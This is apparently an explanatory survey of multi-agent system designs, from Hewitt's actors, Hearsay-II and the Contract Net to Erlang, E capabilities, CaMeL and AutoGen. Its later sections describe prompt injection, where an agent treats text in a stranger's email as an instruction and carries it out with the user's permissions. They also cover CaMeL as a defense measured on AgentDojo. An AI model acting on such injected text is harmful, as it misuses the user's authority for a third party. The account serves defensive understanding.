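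In 1982 Kornfeld used the name "combinatorially implosive" for algorithms in which several approaches running together need less total work than any one of them would need alone. The name plays on combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a search must consider. To achieve this saving on a single problem, the approaches have to exchange results that let each skip part of its search. Switching between across and down clues helps in a crossword for the same reason, because each answer supplies letters for others. Running the approaches independently, as insurance against choosing a slow one, always takes at least as much total work as the fastest would take alone. Kornfeld's results on ten puzzles don't show how much of the saving came from shared results and how much from insurance.

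### Parts that will always disagree

The viewpoints in a puzzle contradict one another only until the program finds the answer, but Hewitt came to think that larger systems would contain contradictions permanently. In *Open Systems*, Hewitt and de Jong (1984) consider systems in which different people develop the parts independently because they compete, live far apart or have different goals. The parts keep changing and share only the ability to communicate.

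In 1985 Hewitt argued that such a system could never be consistent as a whole, because its parts can't look inside one another and nobody can update all of them at once. Hewitt later gave the example of a sales department and an accounting department that disagree about when to book a transaction. Suppose sales counts an order in March, when the customer signs, and accounting counts it in April, when the customer pays. Both rules are sensible, and the departments need their separate figures.

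Ordinary logic works badly here because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a program combines the two departments' records and so contains both "this is a March sale" and "this is not a March sale". From the first statement it can infer "this is a March sale or the company is bankrupt". The second statement rules out the first half, so the program concludes that the company is bankrupt.

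Hewitt (1987), in *Organizational Semantics*, suggested that large computer systems should borrow the methods of human organizations, which can act despite inconsistent beliefs. Logic would still be useful inside microtheories, small bodies of knowledge each meant to be consistent. Where two microtheories conflict, parts of the system would have to negotiate. Hewitt later added that a system should record where its information came from, along with the arguments for and against it. People overseeing the system could then see which department supplied a figure and why another disputed it.

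Hewitt had retreated from the hopes of 1973. He now thought that knowledge about an organization was too interconnected to divide into independent modules. A sales department can replace its software without telling accounting, as long as the messages stay the same. But if it changes what it means by a sale, accounting will misread messages that look the same as before.

The proposal sets out requirements but gives little method for meeting them. It doesn't specify what two departments told to negotiate should do if they can't agree and the tax return is due. Logic is also more capable than the argument implies. Some logics withdraw a conclusion when new information undermines it, and others prevent a contradiction from implying every conclusion. Hewitt later worked on a logic of the second kind. Some facts also need a single answer. A bank can tolerate two views of what counts as a sale,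 but not two balances for one account, which is why the account in the actor model has a single owner.

### Gasser's social account

In 1991 Hewitt published a fuller version of the argument in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. In the same issue, Les Gasser's *Social conceptions of knowledge and action* (1991) critically examined Hewitt's theory and proposed social foundations for distributed AI, the study of systems of several cooperating programs. Gasser wanted to begin with the interaction between agents, treating knowledge and commitments as things that agents produce and maintain together. Researchers in the field often began instead with individual agents that had their own beliefs and goals, and then asked how to coordinate them.

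Suppose, for example, that a sales agent promises delivery on Friday, the warehouse reserves a van and the customer takes the day off. If the sales agent then changes its record to Monday, the commitment to Friday remains, because other people and programs have already arranged their work around it. An observer who read only the sales agent's private state, and not the messages, would get the wrong date.

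How to build a system on this basis is less clear. A programmer has to decide where one agent ends and another begins, and what each one stores. If an agent's commitments depend on what everyone else is doing, the programmer can no longer rely on its interface alone when replacing it. Gasser's account may well describe organizations better than a list of separate beliefs and goals does, but neither his account nor Hewitt's is yet a design for a program.

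### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the MIT laboratory where Hewitt and Kornfeld worked, used the word "society" in a quite different sense. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he proposed that a mind consists of many agents, each too simple to be intelligent. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder switches on others that choose a place to start, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks switches on further agents that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Builder can't do any of this itself and only selects which agents to switch on.

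These agents are too simple to settle a conflict by arguing with one another. Suppose Builder is trying to make the tower taller and another agent, Wrecker, is trying to knock it down. Both work for an agent responsible for play. In Minsky's theory, the longer they remain in conflict, the weaker the play agent becomes against its own rivals, until hunger or sleepiness takes over and the child leaves the blocks.

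Minsky's society has a rough counterpart to the sceptic, an agent called a suppressor, which learns to recognize a bad idea and prevents the person from acting on it. A suppressor only blocks the idea, whereas a sceptic in Ether asserts evidence, such as that 1,681 is 41 × 41, which any other process or a person reading the assertions can check.

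## Hearsay-II and the Contract Net: a shared blackboard and bids for tasks

In Ether, any sprite could respond to any matching assertion, so a program often had more possible work than its processor could do. Two other systems of the period dealt more directly with which part should work on what. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed from 1973 to 1976, kept its partial results on a blackboard, and a scheduler chose each next step. In the Contract Net, which Reid Smith published in 1980, agents announced tasks to one another and bid for them, with no shared store.

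### Guesses on a blackboard

Speech is hard for a program to understand because each stretch of sound can be interpreted in several ways. If the program can't decide between "till" and "tell", or between "rings" and "brings", it has four versions of "tell Bob rings" to consider. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) explains how Hearsay-II used several kinds of knowledge to narrow such choices. Users asked it spoken questions about a collection of AI abstracts, using a restricted grammar and a vocabulary of 1,011 words.

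The blackboard had levels running from measurements of the sound through short segments, syllables, words and word sequences up to phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis, such as that the speaker said "flying" between two points in time, with a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Rival hypotheses could cover the same stretch of sound, and links connected each hypothesis to the lower-level ones that supported it.

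Programs called knowledge sources created the hypotheses. One turned syllables into possible words, another listed the words that the grammar allowed before or after a phrase, and another compared a predicted word with the sound. Knowledge sources never called one another. Each had a condition, which described when it could contribute, and an action, which added hypotheses or changed existing ones. (Ether, by contrast, did not let any part change an assertion.)

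Each knowledge source specified in advance which kinds of change were relevant to it, so the system did not have to test every condition after every step. When a condition held, the system queued the action with a description of the hypotheses that had triggered it and what it would probably add. The scheduler used these descriptions to estimate how much each waiting action would help and ran the most promising one, without needing built-in knowledge of any particular knowledge source.

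### How the program recognized a sentence

Erman and colleagues follow the program through the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. In outline, it went like this:

1. The program divided the sound into segments, grouped them into syllables and proposed 90 words. Four of these were right: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". It had missed "any" and "Feigenbaum".
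2. It joined neighbouring words into four starting points: "are" at the beginning of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75).
3. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are". Comparison with the sound eliminated 277 of them. Of the rest, "Reddy" scored highest, at 85, and "any" came next with 65.
4. The scheduler did not pursue either word yet, and turned to the other starting points. The grammar allowed 100 words before "and Feldman", of which "Feigenbaum" fitted the sound best. "Eight" led nowhere.
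5. "By" fitted before "Feigenbaum and Feldman", and "any" fitted before "by". Since "any" was also the last word of the phrase "are any", the program joined the two phrases into a complete sentence, rated 85.
6. It dropped several dozen rivals that could not beat this rating, tried some others, such as "are Reddy cited by", and stopped when none of them led to a better sentence.

"Reddy" was a better guess than "any" based on sound alone. The program recovered because it kept both words on the blackboard until evidence from the other end of the sentence favoured "any".

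### Accuracy, and a faster rival

Hearsay-II misunderstood 9% of 23 new sentences from a single speaker, or about two sentences. It got at least one word wrong in 19%, but some of those errors did not change the resulting database query.

The scheduler contributed a good deal to this. In one experiment, a version that ran every action whose condition held got 48% of sentences wrong. The version with the scheduler got 29% wrong and needed less than half the processing time. But choosing the most promising guess helped only where the ratings were reliable. At the word level, a correct hypothesis ranked on average between fourth and fifth against about 20 competitors. Following up the highest-rated syllables and words early therefore did harm, so the final version finished each of the lower levels before starting the next.

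The blackboard also made the program easier to change, because one or two people could write a knowledge source without knowing how the other sources worked. The first complete set of knowledge sources, in January 1976, got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. By September the group had replaced it with a substantially different set, using the same framework.

However, HARPY, a less modular program also from Carnegie Mellon, did better. It combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how words run together into one network of 15,000 nodes, which represented every sentence the grammar allowed. It then searched for the path that best matched the sound. On the same task, HARPY misunderstood 5% of sentences and used about a third as much computation. Erman and colleagues attributed its accuracy partly to this efficiency, which let it keep unlikely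 possibilities open for longer, and partly to better rules for word boundaries and more tuning. The network took 13 hours to build, and they expected more complex kinds of knowledge to be hard to fit into it. They concluded that a blackboard is useful while nobody knows a good method for the whole problem. Once someone finds one, a program that applies it directly may be faster and more accurate.

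### Announcements, bids and awards

A blackboard is less suitable when the agents are far apart. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, considered a network of sensors and processors that together map the traffic in a large area. They share no memory, and no machine has enough information to solve the whole problem. An agent with a task becomes its manager and looks for a contractor, in four steps:

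1. **Announcement.** The manager sends out a short description of the task, the conditions an agent must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline.
2. **Bid.** Agents that meet the conditions rank the task against others they have heard about. When an agent is idle, it can bid on the one it prefers.
3. **Award.** The manager compares the bids and sends the winner the data it needs to start. If a bid is good enough, the manager can accept it before the deadline.
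4. **Report.** The contractor sends back its results, in stages if the manager wants them that way. The manager can also cancel the contract.

An agent is a manager or a contractor only within a particular contract, so it can be both at once. A contractor may divide its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager for those parts. Managers and contractors also choose each other. In the traffic example, each sensor bids to a nearby manager, because communication over short distances is more reliable, and each manager chooses among the bids to get sensors of different types spread over its area.

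Awarding tasks one at a time can miss the best overall allocation. Suppose three managers announce tasks one after another, and each bid states how many minutes the agent would need. (Smith's bids can contain any information relevant to the task.) If every agent were free, the bids would be:

| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

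The first manager gives task 1 to A, the fastest. A is now busy and doesn't bid on task 2, so B gets it with a bid of 8 minutes. Only C is left for task 3, which takes it 7 minutes. The total is 17 minutes. If B had done task 1 and A task 2, the total would have been 3 + 3 + 7 = 13. Every manager accepted the best bid it received, but the first couldn't know that using A would save much more time on task 2 than on task 1. If the manager of task 2 had announced its task first, the same procedure would have found the best allocation.

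A single manager that collected all nine figures could easily find the best allocation, but every task would then have to wait for that manager. Smith accepted a similar loss from deadlines, noting that a late bid may at worst lead to a "suboptimum selection of contractors". Bids in the Contract Net are binding, so A can't give up task 1 when a more suitable task appears. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed letting a contractor withdraw if it paid a penalty agreed in advance, and other researchers have gone further by using markets as a form of computation.

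### Bottlenecks, failures and what an observer sees

In Hearsay-II, all communication between knowledge sources went through one blackboard, and one scheduler chose every step. Some work was too detailed for this arrangement, so most knowledge sources kept private tables for their own calculations. When the researchers tried to move such work onto the blackboard, they either failed or made the program intolerably slow.

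The Contract Net has no such centre, but its announcements can overload the network. If one of 100 agents announces a task to all the others, 99 have to read the message and many may bid. Smith's conditions for bidders reduce this traffic. A manager that already knows a suitable agent can offer it the contract directly. When most agents are busy, announcements are largely wasted, so an idle agent can advertise that it is available.

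The designs also fail differently. Hearsay-II could survive a mistake by one knowledge source, because it could often reach the same sentence from more than one starting point, but it could not continue without its blackboard or scheduler. In the Contract Net, no single failure stops agents from making contracts, and a manager that detects a contractor's failure can announce the task again. If the contractor was only slow, two agents then do the same work.

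The blackboard lets an observer see the state of the whole problem in one place. Someone reading it during the example above could see that "Reddy" and "any" were competing hypotheses, how each was rated and what supported them. They would not see the private tables, and because knowledge sources could change hypotheses, the board alone might not show an entry's earlier contents.

Contract Net messages are better evidence of responsibility because they record which agent took on a task, for whom, and what it reported. They don't record why a manager preferred one bid to another, and somebody has to collect them from the whole network. Smith also let a manager and its contractor use a private language to keep their messages short, which would make their work harder for anyone else to follow.

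### Blackboards for language models

Designers of language-model agents have returned to the blackboard. *ARIADNE* (2026) applies it to programming contests, and several 2026 experiments gave large teams of agents a shared forum. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, the control unit does much the same job as Hearsay-II's scheduler, basing its decisions on the question, the current posts and descriptions of what each agent can do.

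Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, tested a design that combines features of the blackboard and the Contract Net. The system answers questions using a large collection of files, without being told which ones are relevant. It divides the files into groups and gives each group to a helper agent, which studies them in advance. Another helper can search the web. A main agent posts requests for data on the blackboard, and every helper reads each request and decides whether it can contribute. The helpers volunteer, as in the Contract Net, but they send their answers immediately instead of bidding and waiting for an award.

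Salemi and colleagues compared this with a lead agent that had the same helpers but chose which of them to ask. These are the average scores on three sets of questions:

| Language model | Lead agent assigns | Helpers volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6% | 31.4% |

Salemi and colleagues report relative improvements of 13% to 57% over the best alternative, though the 57% is a rise of only three percentage points from a very low score. The advantage was greatest in large collections of files. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score on astronomy questions, which drew on 1,556 files, rose from 8.5% to 18.0%. This makes sense because a lead agent can't easily know which helper has the right file among so many.

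The two systems in the comparison did not have equal budgets. On a sample of 50 questions, the blackboard system cost 1.8 times as much as the one with assigned tasks and scored about 19% higher, in roughly the same time. Having every helper consider every request uses more tokens, and some of the improvement may come from that extra work. A fairer test would let the lead agent spend the same amount, for example by consulting more helpers about each request.

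The helpers also can't build on one another's answers. Salemi and colleagues wanted to keep them from influencing each other, so the helpers reply on a separate board that only the main agent can read. This keeps one helper's mistake from misleading the rest, but it also keeps them from combining partial results, as Hearsay-II did when it found "any" by joining work from both ends of the sentence. The main agent has to make all such connections.

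### What a message means

Contract Net agents need a common language for announcements and bids. Smith's protocol defines the form of the messages but leaves most of the vocabulary to each system's designer. That is a problem if different organizations build the agents, so in the 1990s researchers tried to standardize message languages. The two best known were KQML, from a US Defense Department research programme, and FIPA-ACL, from an industry group, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents.

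Both languages separate a message's content from a label that shows what kind of act the message is. In FIPA-ACL, "the van is reserved" is a statement when labelled "inform" and a question when labelled "query-if". A "request" asks the receiver to do something. The idea comes from the philosophy of language, where speech acts are things people do by speaking, such as asserting, asking and promising. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, points out that neither language originally had a way to make a promise. FIPA-ACL did have an "agree" message, but it only informed the receiver that the sender intended to act.

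FIPA-ACL defined these labels in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions. An agent may send "inform" only if it believes the content and doesn't think the receiver already has a view on it. The second condition rules out some ordinary messages. If a buyer and a seller have just agreed on €40, the seller can't end the conversation by repeating the price, since the buyer already knows it.

The first condition raises a more basic difficulty. Suppose a warehouse agent sends "inform: the van is reserved" and there is no van. The agent followed the standard if it believed there was one, and broke it otherwise. Checking this requires determining what the program believed, and Wooldridge argues that nobody knew how to attribute such beliefs and intentions to programs in general. Singh similarly objects, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, that definitions based on beliefs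 and intentions don't suit agents that different people have built in different ways, because there is no uniform way to determine what such agents believe or intend.

Wooldridge's solution was to replace belief with knowledge, which he defined exactly for programs. An agent knows something if it is true in every possible state of the system where the agent's memory and position in its program are the same as they are now. Suppose the warehouse agent sets a variable to 1 when it reserves a van. If the variable can be 1 only while the reservation exists, then whenever it is 1, the agent knows that the van is reserved. If another agent can cancel the reservation without changing the variable, the variable can be 1 whether or not a van is reserved. The agent then doesn't know that it has a van, and it breaks the rules if it sends the message.

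This lets a mathematical proof settle the question, but the proof has to cover every program in the system. A company could use such a proof to check its own agents, but it would be little use to a customer who sees only the messages and not the seller's code.

### Public commitments

Singh's alternative was to define messages by their social effects, in particular the commitments they create between agents. An observer can then compare what an agent has committed itself to with what it does. Suppose a seller and a buyer exchange these messages:

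| Time | Event | Commitments afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | Seller offers 50 chairs for €2,000, valid until noon | Seller must honour an acceptance before noon |
| Monday, 11:00 | Buyer accepts, with delivery due on Friday | Seller must deliver by Friday; buyer must pay on delivery |
| Friday, midnight | No chairs have arrived | Seller has broken its commitment |

It does not matter whether the seller ever intended to deliver. The buyer needs only the messages, the rules both sides accepted and evidence about the delivery. The seller can keep its program secret or replace it, as long as the new program fulfils the old commitments. As in Gasser's account, the commitment does not depend on the agent's records.

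Commitments can cover statements too. A rule might make any agent that sends "the van is reserved" responsible for the cost if there is no van. An honest mistake and a lie then have the same consequence, which is often what a customer wants. The rule is less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust the agent again, because an agent that makes mistakes and one that deceives may behave differently next time. People must also agree on the rules, including when an agent may cancel a commitment, and someone must enforce them.

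### A2A

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 to let agents from different companies work together, and later transferred it to the Linux Foundation. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its skills, its network address and how other programs should identify themselves. Another agent can read the card and send a message containing text, files or structured data. The receiver may answer at once or open a task, which gets an identifier. A2A defines the states a task can be in, such as working, waiting for more input, completed, failed or rejected. It also defines ways to send updates, so the sender doesn't have to wait during a long job.

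A2A treats agents as opaque, meaning they can cooperate without revealing their memory, plans or tools. It also doesn't define messages by what the sender believes. Each message is labelled as coming from the client or from the agent doing the work, but no standard label distinguishes a promise from a guess. If a travel agent built on a language model writes "I'll hold the room until six", the protocol delivers the sentence, and the two parties have to decide what it means.

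An agent's card resembles the description of abilities in a Contract Net bid, but the core A2A protocol has no procedure for choosing an agent by announcing a task to several and comparing their offers. It also doesn't verify that an agent has the skills on its card, or that it properly did a task it marks as completed. A log of A2A messages can record that an agent accepted a booking and reported it complete at 3:15, but the customer still has to ask the hotel whether there is a room.

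## Erlang and E: containing failures and limiting authority

An agent that uses A2A can report that its task has failed, but programmers still have to decide what happens next and how much the agent should be able to access. The programming languages Erlang and E build answers to these questions into the way a program's parts communicate. Erlang, which engineers at the Swedish telecoms manufacturer Ericsson began developing in 1986, keeps one part's failure from damaging the rest. E, which dates from the late 1990s, limits what each part can do.

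### Programs that contain errors

A telephone exchange handles tens of thousands of calls at once, and its owners expect less than two hours of downtime in 40 years. Engineers have to replace its software while it is running. *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (Armstrong, 2003), a doctoral thesis by one of Erlang's designers, assumes that programs this large will always contain errors and examines how they can still behave reasonably. A spare machine protects against broken hardware, but as Armstrong pointed out when announcing the thesis, a spare copy of a faulty program does not help because it has the same fault.

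Erlang divides a program into processes that behave as if each ran on its own computer. These processes are much like actors, except that messages from one process to another arrive in the order they were sent. Armstrong prefers asynchronous messages because a sender that had to wait for a faulty receiver might wait forever, which would spread the fault. The isolation is incomplete because processes on the same machine still compete for its processor and memory.

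A programmer can link two processes. If an error kills one of them, the other receives a signal with the reason and normally dies too. This suits processes that can't do their shared job with one of them missing. A process can instead be set to receive these signals as ordinary messages, which lets it survive and respond. The signal may be wrong, because a broken network connection can look like the death of the process at the other end.

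### Let it crash

Suppose a specification requires a program to translate the instruction "load" into 1 and "store" into 2, but doesn't mention "jump". Armstrong's advice is to write only those two rules and "let it crash". When "jump" arrives, no rule matches and the process stops. Another process, whose own state is undamaged, then handles the failure. If the programmer had added a rule as a precaution to translate anything else into 0, the program would have carried on with an instruction nobody intended.

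In Erlang, that other process is usually a supervisor, which starts workers, watches them and restarts them when they fail. Supervisors can also watch other supervisors, forming a tree. If the workers are independent, an "or" supervisor restarts only the one that failed. If they depend on one another, an "and" supervisor stops and restarts them all. A supervisor that has to restart its workers too often fails itself, which passes the problem to the supervisor above it.

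Armstrong demonstrates this with an "or" supervisor and three workers, one of which assembles messages from pieces until it has a specified number of characters. Steps 1 to 3 below come from the thesis. Steps 4 and 5 apply its rules to a larger tree, in which an "and" supervisor manages both this group and the network connection that supplies the pieces.

1. The assembler learns that three characters are coming and then receives "oops", which has four. It has no rule for too many characters, so it crashes.
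2. An entry in the error log shows that the assembler was expecting three characters, had none so far, and had just received "oops".
3. The supervisor starts a new assembler and leaves the other two workers alone. The new assembler handles the next message correctly.
4. Suppose the connection is faulty and keeps adding characters. Each new assembler crashes as well. The supervisor allows five restarts in 1,000 seconds, so at the sixth crash it stops its other workers and fails.
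5. The "and" supervisor stops the connection and restarts everything below it. If a fresh connection works properly, the trouble is over. If not, the failures continue up the tree, and when the top supervisor fails, the system stops.

Restarting a process also erases its memory. Another of Armstrong's workers stores values under names. He saved the value 1 under the name "a", then crashed the worker on purpose. The supervisor restarted it, but it could no longer find "a". A restart clears useful data from the private state along with any errors, so programs have to save important data somewhere that survives a crash.

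### Evidence from the AXD301

Ericsson used Erlang in the AXD301, a switch for telephone and data networks. In December 2001 its software included 1.1 million lines of Erlang. Armstrong looked through Ericsson's trouble reports for signs that the method worked.

One report, from May 2003, concerned a function with hundreds of lines of cases but none for one kind of performance measurement. The process crashed and the measurement failed, without disturbing any calls. The crash report gave the function, the values that had caused the error, and the processes above the crashed one in the tree. Armstrong could find the gap in the code from this information, though he had no idea what the error meant. Another fault set off a series of error reports while calls continued. Ericsson corrected it only in a later version, partly because the fault had done no obvious harm.

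The reports give stronger evidence for restarting a single process than for passing failures up the tree. Ulf Wiger, the switch's chief software architect, found that restarting a failed process often worked, but that if it didn't, restarting the level above generally didn't help either, so the AXD301's trees were quite flat. His finding fits the computer scientist Jim Gray's 1985 conjecture that most faults in working software are temporary and disappear when the program retries from a clean state. If a fault remains after one clean restart, restarting more of the system will often fail to remove it.

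Supervision was only part of what protected a call. Six processes set up each call. The switch then deleted them, kept a record of about a kilobyte, and sent a copy to a partner machine, which could take over if the hardware failed during the conversation. If the hardware failed during setup, the switch lost the call and the caller's equipment had to try again.

People often say the AXD301 was available 99.9999999% of the time, which would mean about 0.03 seconds of downtime a year. There is almost no evidence for this figure. Armstrong's only source was a slide presentation about one customer's network of 11 machines, and it did not document the calculation. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) credits Ericsson's Erlang switches with the more ordinary "five nines", or 99.999%, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Engineers at Ericsson assured Armstrong that recovery and live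 upgrades worked, but the log files did not record them. Losing a machine also hardly counted as an event, because the network was designed to survive it. The trouble reports are, however, good evidence that the switch confined individual errors.

Armstrong recognized that a system can go wrong even if none of its processes crashes. His thesis proposes specifying which messages two processes may exchange, and in what order, and placing a checker between them. For example, a client might be allowed to read a file only after opening it and before closing it. If the client tries to read a closed file, the checker can report which side broke the rules, but it can't verify that the file contains the right information.

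### Access without excess

A process between two others can also limit the requests one can send to the other. This design is common in E, the main subject of Miller's thesis. Miller begins with the card game Solitaire, which needs a window, some computing time and one file for the scores. Yet on an ordinary computer, it can read the user's email and delete any file the user can delete, so an error in the game puts the user's email and files at risk. Miller's remedy is the principle of least authority, which gives each program only the access it needs.

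How much authority a program needs depends on how it refers to the resources it uses. The Unix operating system has two commands that can copy a file. The command "cp" receives the names of the two files and opens them itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. The command "cat" can receive the two files already open. It then needs access only to those two files, although Unix also gives it the user's full access.

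E works like "cat" throughout. Its objects hold capabilities, which are unforgeable references that name an object and give the right to use it. An object can use only what it holds a capability for, and it gets capabilities in essentially the same ways an actor gets addresses. Miller thinks that Erlang's process addresses are capabilities too, but he criticizes Erlang programmers for usually having a process include its own address in a request, because the receiver can then send it other messages besides the answer. In E, the sender can create a separate object that accepts only the answer, and send a reference to that object instead.

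### A forwarder with an off switch

A capability gives full and permanent access to its object, which may be more than the owner wants to grant. Suppose Ann wants to let a bookkeeping program check her account balance, but only this week. If she sends the program a reference to the account, it can also withdraw money, and she can't take the reference back.

Ann can instead create two objects, a forwarder and a gate, that share an on/off setting. The forwarder accepts only questions about the balance and passes them to the account while the setting is on. Only the gate can change the setting. Ann gives the bookkeeper the forwarder and keeps the gate.

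| Event | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper asks the forwarder for the balance | on | Forwarder asks the account and returns €500 |
| Bookkeeper asks the forwarder to withdraw €100 | on | Forwarder refuses, and the account receives nothing |
| Ann sends "disable" to the gate | off | Gate changes the setting |
| Bookkeeper asks the forwarder for the balance | off | Forwarder returns an error |

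Every request passes through the forwarder, so it could also keep a log for Ann without any change to the account or the bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper passes its reference to a second program, that program gets the same limited access and loses it when the bookkeeper does. The log might not show which of the two sent a request, so Ann should create a separate forwarder for each program she wants to watch.

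The arrangement fails if the account includes its own address in a reply, because the bookkeeper can then bypass the forwarder. Miller's solution is a "membrane", which puts a forwarder around every reference that crosses it in either direction and controls all the forwarders with one gate. The gate cannot take back information the bookkeeper has already received, such as the €500 balance.

Redell had described this kind of forwarder in 1974, but some researchers still argued that capability systems could not withdraw access. In Miller's view, they looked only at direct permissions. The bookkeeper had permission to use only the forwarder, not the account. It still has that permission, but the forwarder no longer passes its messages to the account. The same mistake could mislead someone overseeing the system, because a list of everything with direct access to the account would include the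 forwarder and omit the bookkeeper.

### The confused deputy

Miller credits Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* with explaining why a reference should combine an object's name with the right to use it. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates other programs, on a computer whose users paid for their time. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could give it the name of a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it replaced the billing records with debugging output.

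The compiler was a deputy for both the system's owner and the user, and it couldn't distinguish whose permission it was using. With capabilities, the user would have to pass the compiler a reference to the output file instead of a name. The user held no reference to the billing file, so they couldn't pass one. The compiler would write its statistics with its own reference and the debugging output with the user's.

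Capabilities do not prevent a program from misusing access it legitimately holds. Miller notes that a corrupted Solitaire with only the access it needs could still misreport the score. Similarly, Ann's bookkeeper could read €500 and report €5,000. A program can also let others use its access. If it writes whatever it receives into a file, anyone who can send it messages can in effect write to that file. What a part can cause to happen therefore depends on which references it holds and how the parts it communicates with behave.

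There is also much less practical evidence for E than for Erlang. Miller wrote that Erlang had achieved far more commercially than E, and reported that David Wagner and Dean Tribble had found many vulnerabilities when they reviewed a web browser built in E.

### Failures that do not look like failures

A supervisor can restart a language-model agent when its program crashes, a tool returns an error or a time limit passes. But an agent that writes a plausible wrong answer finishes normally, so the supervisor detects no failure. Similarly, Armstrong's assembler crashed because "oops" was too long, but it would have delivered three wrong letters without crashing.

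Armstrong recommends turning requirements into checks that stop a process when it violates them. This helps with agents where such checks exist. For example, a program can run tests on an agent's code or confirm that a quotation appears in the document the agent cited. It is much harder to write a check that detects when a summary leaves out the most important point.

Restarting an agent gives it an empty context window, which removes an earlier misunderstanding but also any work the agent had not saved. Because a model's output varies, a second attempt may succeed where the first failed, but if a confusing document caused the mistake, the new agent may well repeat it. Restarting also does not undo actions the first agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

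Limits on authority carry over more easily, because they don't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. An agent that can only read one folder can't delete a file, however badly it misunderstands its task. But an agent that reads outside material and has useful tools can easily become a confused deputy. The user's instructions and the text of a stranger's email enter the same context window, and the agent may treat part of the email as an instruction and carry it out with the user's permissions. Security researchers call text that has this effect a prompt injection.

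### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It separates deciding what to do from reading untrusted material, using two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). Suppose a user asks it to book the meeting room that Ben suggested by email and to send him a confirmation.

1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds Ben's email, extracts the name of the room, books it and writes to Ben.
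2. The other model reads the email. It has no tools and can only return a value, such as "Room 4".
3. The interpreter labels this value as coming from Ben's email, and the label stays with the value and anything computed from it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules. These might allow an email to determine which room to book, but not who receives a private document.

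Text in the email that looks like an instruction can affect the value that the reading model returns, but it can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL's labels are also called capabilities, but while a capability in E lets the object holding it use another object, a CaMeL capability belongs to a piece of data and records where the data came from and who may receive it.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with sandboxing, which limits what a program can do as a whole. A sandbox might permit or forbid all email, whereas CaMeL can allow or block each message based on where its contents came from. CaMeL's checks are outside the language model, so they also work with a model whose internal workings nobody can inspect. The planner writes its plans in a restricted version of the programming language Python, some features of which make it difficult to prove where information will go before a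 plan runs.

On AgentDojo, a set of tasks involving email, banking and travel, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the protection. Some loss is expected because the planner can't adapt to text it isn't allowed to read. The design is therefore poorly suited to a request to do whatever Ben's email asks. The rules also don't catch misreadings. If Ben suggested Room 14 and the reading model returned "Room 4", the value would have the correct label and the interpreter would book the wrong room.

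In 2026 Hanna Foerster and colleagues extended the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Such agents normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one, which conflicts with planning before reading. The group's planner instead writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for the different screens that might appear. On OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, this kept at most 57% of leading models' unrestricted performance. What appears on the screen can still determine which branch the agent takes, so the planner has to ensure that the user would accept every branch.

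## AutoGen: language-model agents as actors

AutoGen is a Microsoft library for building systems of language-model agents. Microsoft released the first version in autumn 2023, and its agents worked together by chatting. Microsoft then rebuilt the library on the actor model and released the new version in January 2025. Its agents have addresses and private state and send asynchronous messages, much like Erlang's processes. But a language model decides what an agent does with a message, and the actor model has no rules for that decision.

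### From group chat to actors

Developers who used the first version could put ready-made agents into a group chat, including one that passed on a person's comments. According to Microsoft's *New AutoGen Architecture Preview* (2024), they found this an easy way to start. As they built more, some wanted agents to act in a fixed, predictable order or wanted to add agents written in other programming languages, and large teams of agents proved hard to debug. Microsoft Research's *AutoGen v0.4* adds that users had too few ways to intervene.

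In early 2024 the group tried several other architectures and settled on actors. In his talk *AutoGen v0.4*, Gagan Bansal emphasizes that the actor architecture separates the delivery of messages from what agents do with them. A program called the runtime delivers all the messages, so developers can watch them in one place, whatever is inside the agents. The agents can also run in separate processes. Microsoft presented these as benefits but gave no measurements, such as how much faster developers found errors. The actor layer is called Core, and a simpler layer on top of it, AgentChat, keeps the group chats.

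### One message through the runtime

An AutoGen address has two parts, an agent type and a key that picks out one agent of that type. A sender that doesn't know who should receive a message can publish it to a topic instead. Topics also have two parts, a type and a source. Microsoft's *Topic and Subscription* uses the example of agents that deal with issues, which are bug reports and requests on the code-sharing site GitHub. With a few details added, a message about issue 9 travels like this:

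1. **Topic.** A program that watches GitHub publishes the text of the report to the topic ("github_issues", "issue 9").
2. **Address.** The runtime finds a subscription that connects "github_issues" to the agent type "triage_agent". It uses the topic's source as the key, which gives the address ("triage_agent", "issue 9").
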